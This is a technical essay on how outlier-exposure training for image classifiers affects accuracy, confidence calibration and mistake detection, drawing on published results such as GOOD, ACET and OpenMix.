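In theory, outlier exposure need not affect accuracy. Ideal training turns each class probability p into q × p + (1 − q)/n, where q is again the probability that the image is ordinary. This moves all n class probabilities towards 1/n but keeps them in the same order. Adding a reject class, however, can change the top label. Suppose an unusual photograph of a cat has q = 0.5, and an ordinary network would give "cat" a probability of 90%. With a reject class, "cat" gets 45% and "reject" gets 50%, so the network wrongly rejects the photograph. With outlier exposure and three classes, "cat" gets 61.7% and remains the label.

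Real networks have limited capacity and training data, so the two parts of the loss can conflict when outliers share features with the known classes. A larger λ gives more weight to the outlier part. Hendrycks and colleagues chose λ = 0.5 so that the effect on accuracy would be negligible, and they began fine-tuning at one hundredth of the original training's initial learning rate. The small drop in accuracy they found is therefore partly a result of these settings. They do not report how accuracy changes as λ grows.

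Adding an outlier class to a trained classifier can also disrupt the features it has learned. Shah found this with an apple-leaf classifier and therefore restarted from general ImageNet weights. In the BootOOD paper, Wang and colleagues argue that making the main classifier accommodate many kinds of outlier can lower its accuracy, which is one reason their method uses no real outliers.

The GOOD experiments suggest that overlap between the outliers and the known classes, another suspected cause of lower accuracy, mainly affects confidence. Bitterwolf and colleagues raised the share of outliers with an enforced confidence ceiling from 60% to 95%, which included more images that are hard to tell from ordinary ones. Average confidence on ordinary images fell from 71.7% to 53.1%, while accuracy went from 90.2% to 90.4%. One would expect this if the training pulls the class probabilities together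 without changing their order.

### Why accuracy might rise

The clearest gains are 0.9 points for the Wide ResNet that saw outliers from the start and 0.8 points for outlier exposure on the nine animal groups. The outliers may have helped because they are extra photographs from which the network can learn useful features, even without class labels. The outliers for the animal classifier were the remaining ImageNet images, which are the same kind of photograph as those in the known classes.

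The uniform target may also act as regularisation, discouraging the network from fitting accidental patterns in a limited training set. If grass appears in many outliers, the network has to stop treating it as strong evidence for "horse". This could help it classify new images of horses in other settings.

Neither paper separates these explanations. An experiment could do so by training on the same photographs with a different target, such as predicting how each picture had been rotated. If accuracy rose by as much, the photographs themselves would be the likely cause. The benefit does not always appear, since ResNet-18 gained nothing on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 from outlier exposure with OpenImages.

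### The cost of searching for worst cases

When ACET searched around noise during training, its accuracy stayed within half a point of ordinary training on all four datasets. Searching around photographs reduced accuracy more, by 4.4 points for ACET and 9.1 points for ATOM on CIFAR-100. ATOM gained some protection against a search, but ACET gained almost no protection.

The search may not be the only cause of these losses. Meinke and colleagues trained both methods with the ATOM researchers' code on their own network, so other training settings may also have differed from the ordinary network's. In the GOOD paper, ACET scored 89.3% on CIFAR-10 against 90.1% for ordinary training, but ACET trained for about 100 epochs instead of 420.

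Protecting ordinary images against small changes usually costs more. Meinke and colleagues cite this loss of accuracy as a reason for searching only around outliers. Bitterwolf and colleagues give figures for certified training, which uses interval bounds to prove that small changes cannot alter an ordinary image's label:

| Known classes | Certified labels on ordinary images | GOOD's certified ceilings on outliers |
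|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 85.2% (changes up to 0.01) | 96.3% (changes up to 0.03) |
| CIFAR-10 | 71.2% (changes up to 0.008) | 90.1% (changes up to 0.01) |

The percentages are clean accuracies. GOOD's networks for these two datasets were somewhat deeper and wider than those in the earlier work on which Bitterwolf and colleagues modelled them, so part of the gap may come from the design. But the training goals could also plausibly affect accuracy differently. To keep the label constant around every cat and dog image, a network must move the boundary between the two classes away from all the training images, and it may have to ignore useful details that are easy to alter. Keeping confidence low around a chimpanzee image doesn't directly require the network to move that boundary.

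### Larger losses in newer tests

Shinohara and Aizawa combined outlier exposure with weight averaging, which builds one network from copies saved at different stages of training. The standard version learns how much each copy should count. Their version can also adjust the dominant part of each copy's last-layer weights separately. They trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, with 300,000 Tiny Images as outliers.

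| Final training stage | Accuracy without outlier exposure | Accuracy with outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 73.94% | 73.94% |
| Standard weight averaging | 72.55% | 69.94% |
| Their weight averaging | 75.04% | 72.69% |

Outlier exposure lowered the accuracy of both averaging methods by more than two points. It also improved detection, raising the AUROC of the paper's own method on house numbers from 79.0% to 82.9%. Accuracy may have fallen because averaging can only combine a limited set of saved weights, which leaves fewer ways to keep both parts of the training loss low.

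The two accuracy figures for fine-tuning are identical, which would require each network to label exactly 7,394 of the 10,000 test images correctly, although the networks gave different results on outliers. The paper may have reused one figure in both of its accuracy tables, so the match is less informative than it looks.

Outlier exposure can also reduce accuracy in ways that standard test sets miss, because their images resemble the training images. Li and colleagues tested a ResNet-18 under covariate shift, where the classes stay the same but the images look different, as when a classifier trained on photographs has to label drawings. Outlier exposure reduced accuracy by more than 10% across their test sets. They attribute the drop to training the network to be uncertain about a very large range of inputs.

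Such uncertainty can lead to errors. If a drawing of a cat gets the logits 0.2, 0.1 and 0 for cat, dog and horse, the classifier predicts "cat" with a probability of 36.7%. Overestimating the dog logit by just over 0.1 would change the label to "dog". With logits of 4, 1 and 0, the error would have to exceed 3. Ideal training would keep the correct order in both cases, but a real network may not when all its outputs are nearly equal.

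Average accuracy can also hide losses on particular classes. *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure* (2026) replaced some ordinary objects in street images with unfamiliar ones and trained a detector to put the unfamiliar objects in an extra class. Average precision, which reflects how well the detector finds, locates and names objects, fell from 58.3% to 57.1% for cars. It fell more for bicycles, from 35.8% to 32.3%, and for trailers, from 16.6% to 13.4%, a loss of almost a fifth.

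Scores for the rare classes may have fallen partly because the replacements removed some of their few training examples. Buses are also rare, but the researchers did not replace any of them, and the bus score fell by only 0.7 points. Competition from the extra class therefore probably does less damage than losing training examples. Outlier exposure with a separate auxiliary set removes no ordinary examples, so this result does not directly apply to it. But a uniform target may still suit unbalanced classes poorly, because it trains the network to give a rare class as much probability as a common one. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest using the class frequencies as the target then, though uniform targets worked well enough on their datasets.

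### Lower confidence on ordinary images

A network can keep its accuracy and still become much less confident about the images it labels correctly. In a well-calibrated network, average confidence equals accuracy. The table compares the two for CIFAR-10 networks that Bitterwolf and colleagues trained with Tiny Images as outliers.

| Training | Accuracy | Mean maximum confidence | Confidence minus accuracy |
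|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90.1% | 95.1% | +5.0 points |
| CCU | 91.6% | 89.4% | −2.2 points |
| CEDA | 88.6% | 87.0% | −1.6 points |
| Outlier exposure | 90.7% | 85.1% | −5.6 points |
| ACET | 89.3% | 71.8% | −17.5 points |
| GOOD, 80% of outliers | 90.1% | 64.1% | −26.0 points |
| GOOD, 95% of outliers | 90.4% | 53.1% | −37.3 points |

Ordinary training left the network overconfident, and outlier exposure made it underconfident by about as much. The methods that lower confidence throughout a neighbourhood of each outlier reduced confidence on ordinary images much more than outlier exposure did.

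This matters for a system that sends predictions below a fixed confidence threshold, such as 90%, to a person for review. With ten classes, confidence can't fall below 10%, so if the average is 64.1%, at most 68% of the images can reach the threshold. A person would have to review at least 32% of the ordinary images, even though the GOOD network labels nine out of ten correctly.

The choice of outliers probably explains much of the drop in confidence. When CEDA and ACET used noise instead of photographs, average confidence on CIFAR-10 stayed within 0.3 points of ordinary training. The house-number classifier also lost little confidence when the outliers were photographs, which rarely look like its own classes. Its average confidence was 97.7% after ordinary training, 97.0% after outlier exposure, 93.5% after ACET and 91.5% with GOOD's ceiling on every outlier. Even with GOOD, the gap between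 its average confidence and its accuracy of 96.3% was much smaller than in the CIFAR-10 networks.

Temperature tuning can correct average underconfidence by dividing the logits by a number below one, but this also raises confidence on outliers. With a temperature of 0.5, confidence on an ordinary image with an output of (0.80, 0.15, 0.05) rises from 80% to 96.2%, and confidence on an outlier with an output of (0.45, 0.30, 0.25) rises from 45% to 57.0%. Some of the benefit of outlier exposure can remain, as it did in the calibration tests by Hendrycks and colleagues, who fitted a new temperature afterward.

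The averages do not show which ordinary images lost the most confidence. The formula for ideal outlier exposure suggests that unusual images would lose the most, because they get a lower q. A cat photographed from an odd angle or in poor light may look more like the auxiliary set than the cats in the training set. For a medical classifier, the equivalent might be a rare form of a known disease. Low confidence could prompt a useful review, but could also lead a system to discard a correct diagnosis.

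### Flagging mistakes on known classes

Confidence is also useful for finding ordinary mistakes, such as a dog labelled "cat", if mistakes have lower confidence than correct predictions. AlexNet's confidence already separated the two fairly well before any outlier training. Nguyen and colleagues found a median confidence of 86.7% on ImageNet photographs that it labelled correctly and 33.7% on those it got wrong. They do not give the same comparison for the retrained network.

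Outlier exposure could weaken this separation by mixing two kinds of uncertainty. For example, an ordinary network might be given a clear photograph of a dog that looks like a cat and a dark photograph of an actual cat. It labels both "cat", with 60% confidence for the dog photograph and 95% for the cat photograph. A confidence threshold of 80% would flag only the mislabeled dog.

Suppose q is 0.99 for the clear photograph and 0.4 for the dark one. With three classes, ideal outlier exposure gives the dog 59.7% confidence and the cat 58.0%, so the correct prediction now has slightly lower confidence than the mistake. If most mistakes instead occur on images that resemble outliers, the same training would lower confidence on those mistakes and make them easier to flag.

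The calibration results from Hendrycks and colleagues do not show which effect is larger. The researchers also report a soft F1 score, which is high when a network gives low confidence to its mistakes and high confidence to its correct predictions. On CIFAR-10, it rose from 39.9% to 69.7% after outlier exposure. But these tests counted every outlier as a mistake. If a network misclassifies about 5% of ordinary images, a test with 100 ordinary images and 100 outliers would count about 105 mistakes, 100 of them outliers. The score could therefore rise sharply even if the network became worse at giving low confidence to its errors on ordinary images.

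*OpenMix* (2023) uses outliers to help detect a classifier's mistakes on known classes. It cites several papers claiming that no existing method performed well at detecting both outliers and these mistakes. This suggests that success at one task is poor evidence of success at the other, but it doesn't establish that outlier exposure makes mistakes harder to find, because the claim is about existing methods as a group. *OpenMix* reports that its method handles both tasks and also gets good results under distribution shift and on long-tailed datasets, where a few classes have most of the images and many others have very few. If those results hold, outlier data can help detect a classifier's mistakes, but the training has to be designed for that purpose.
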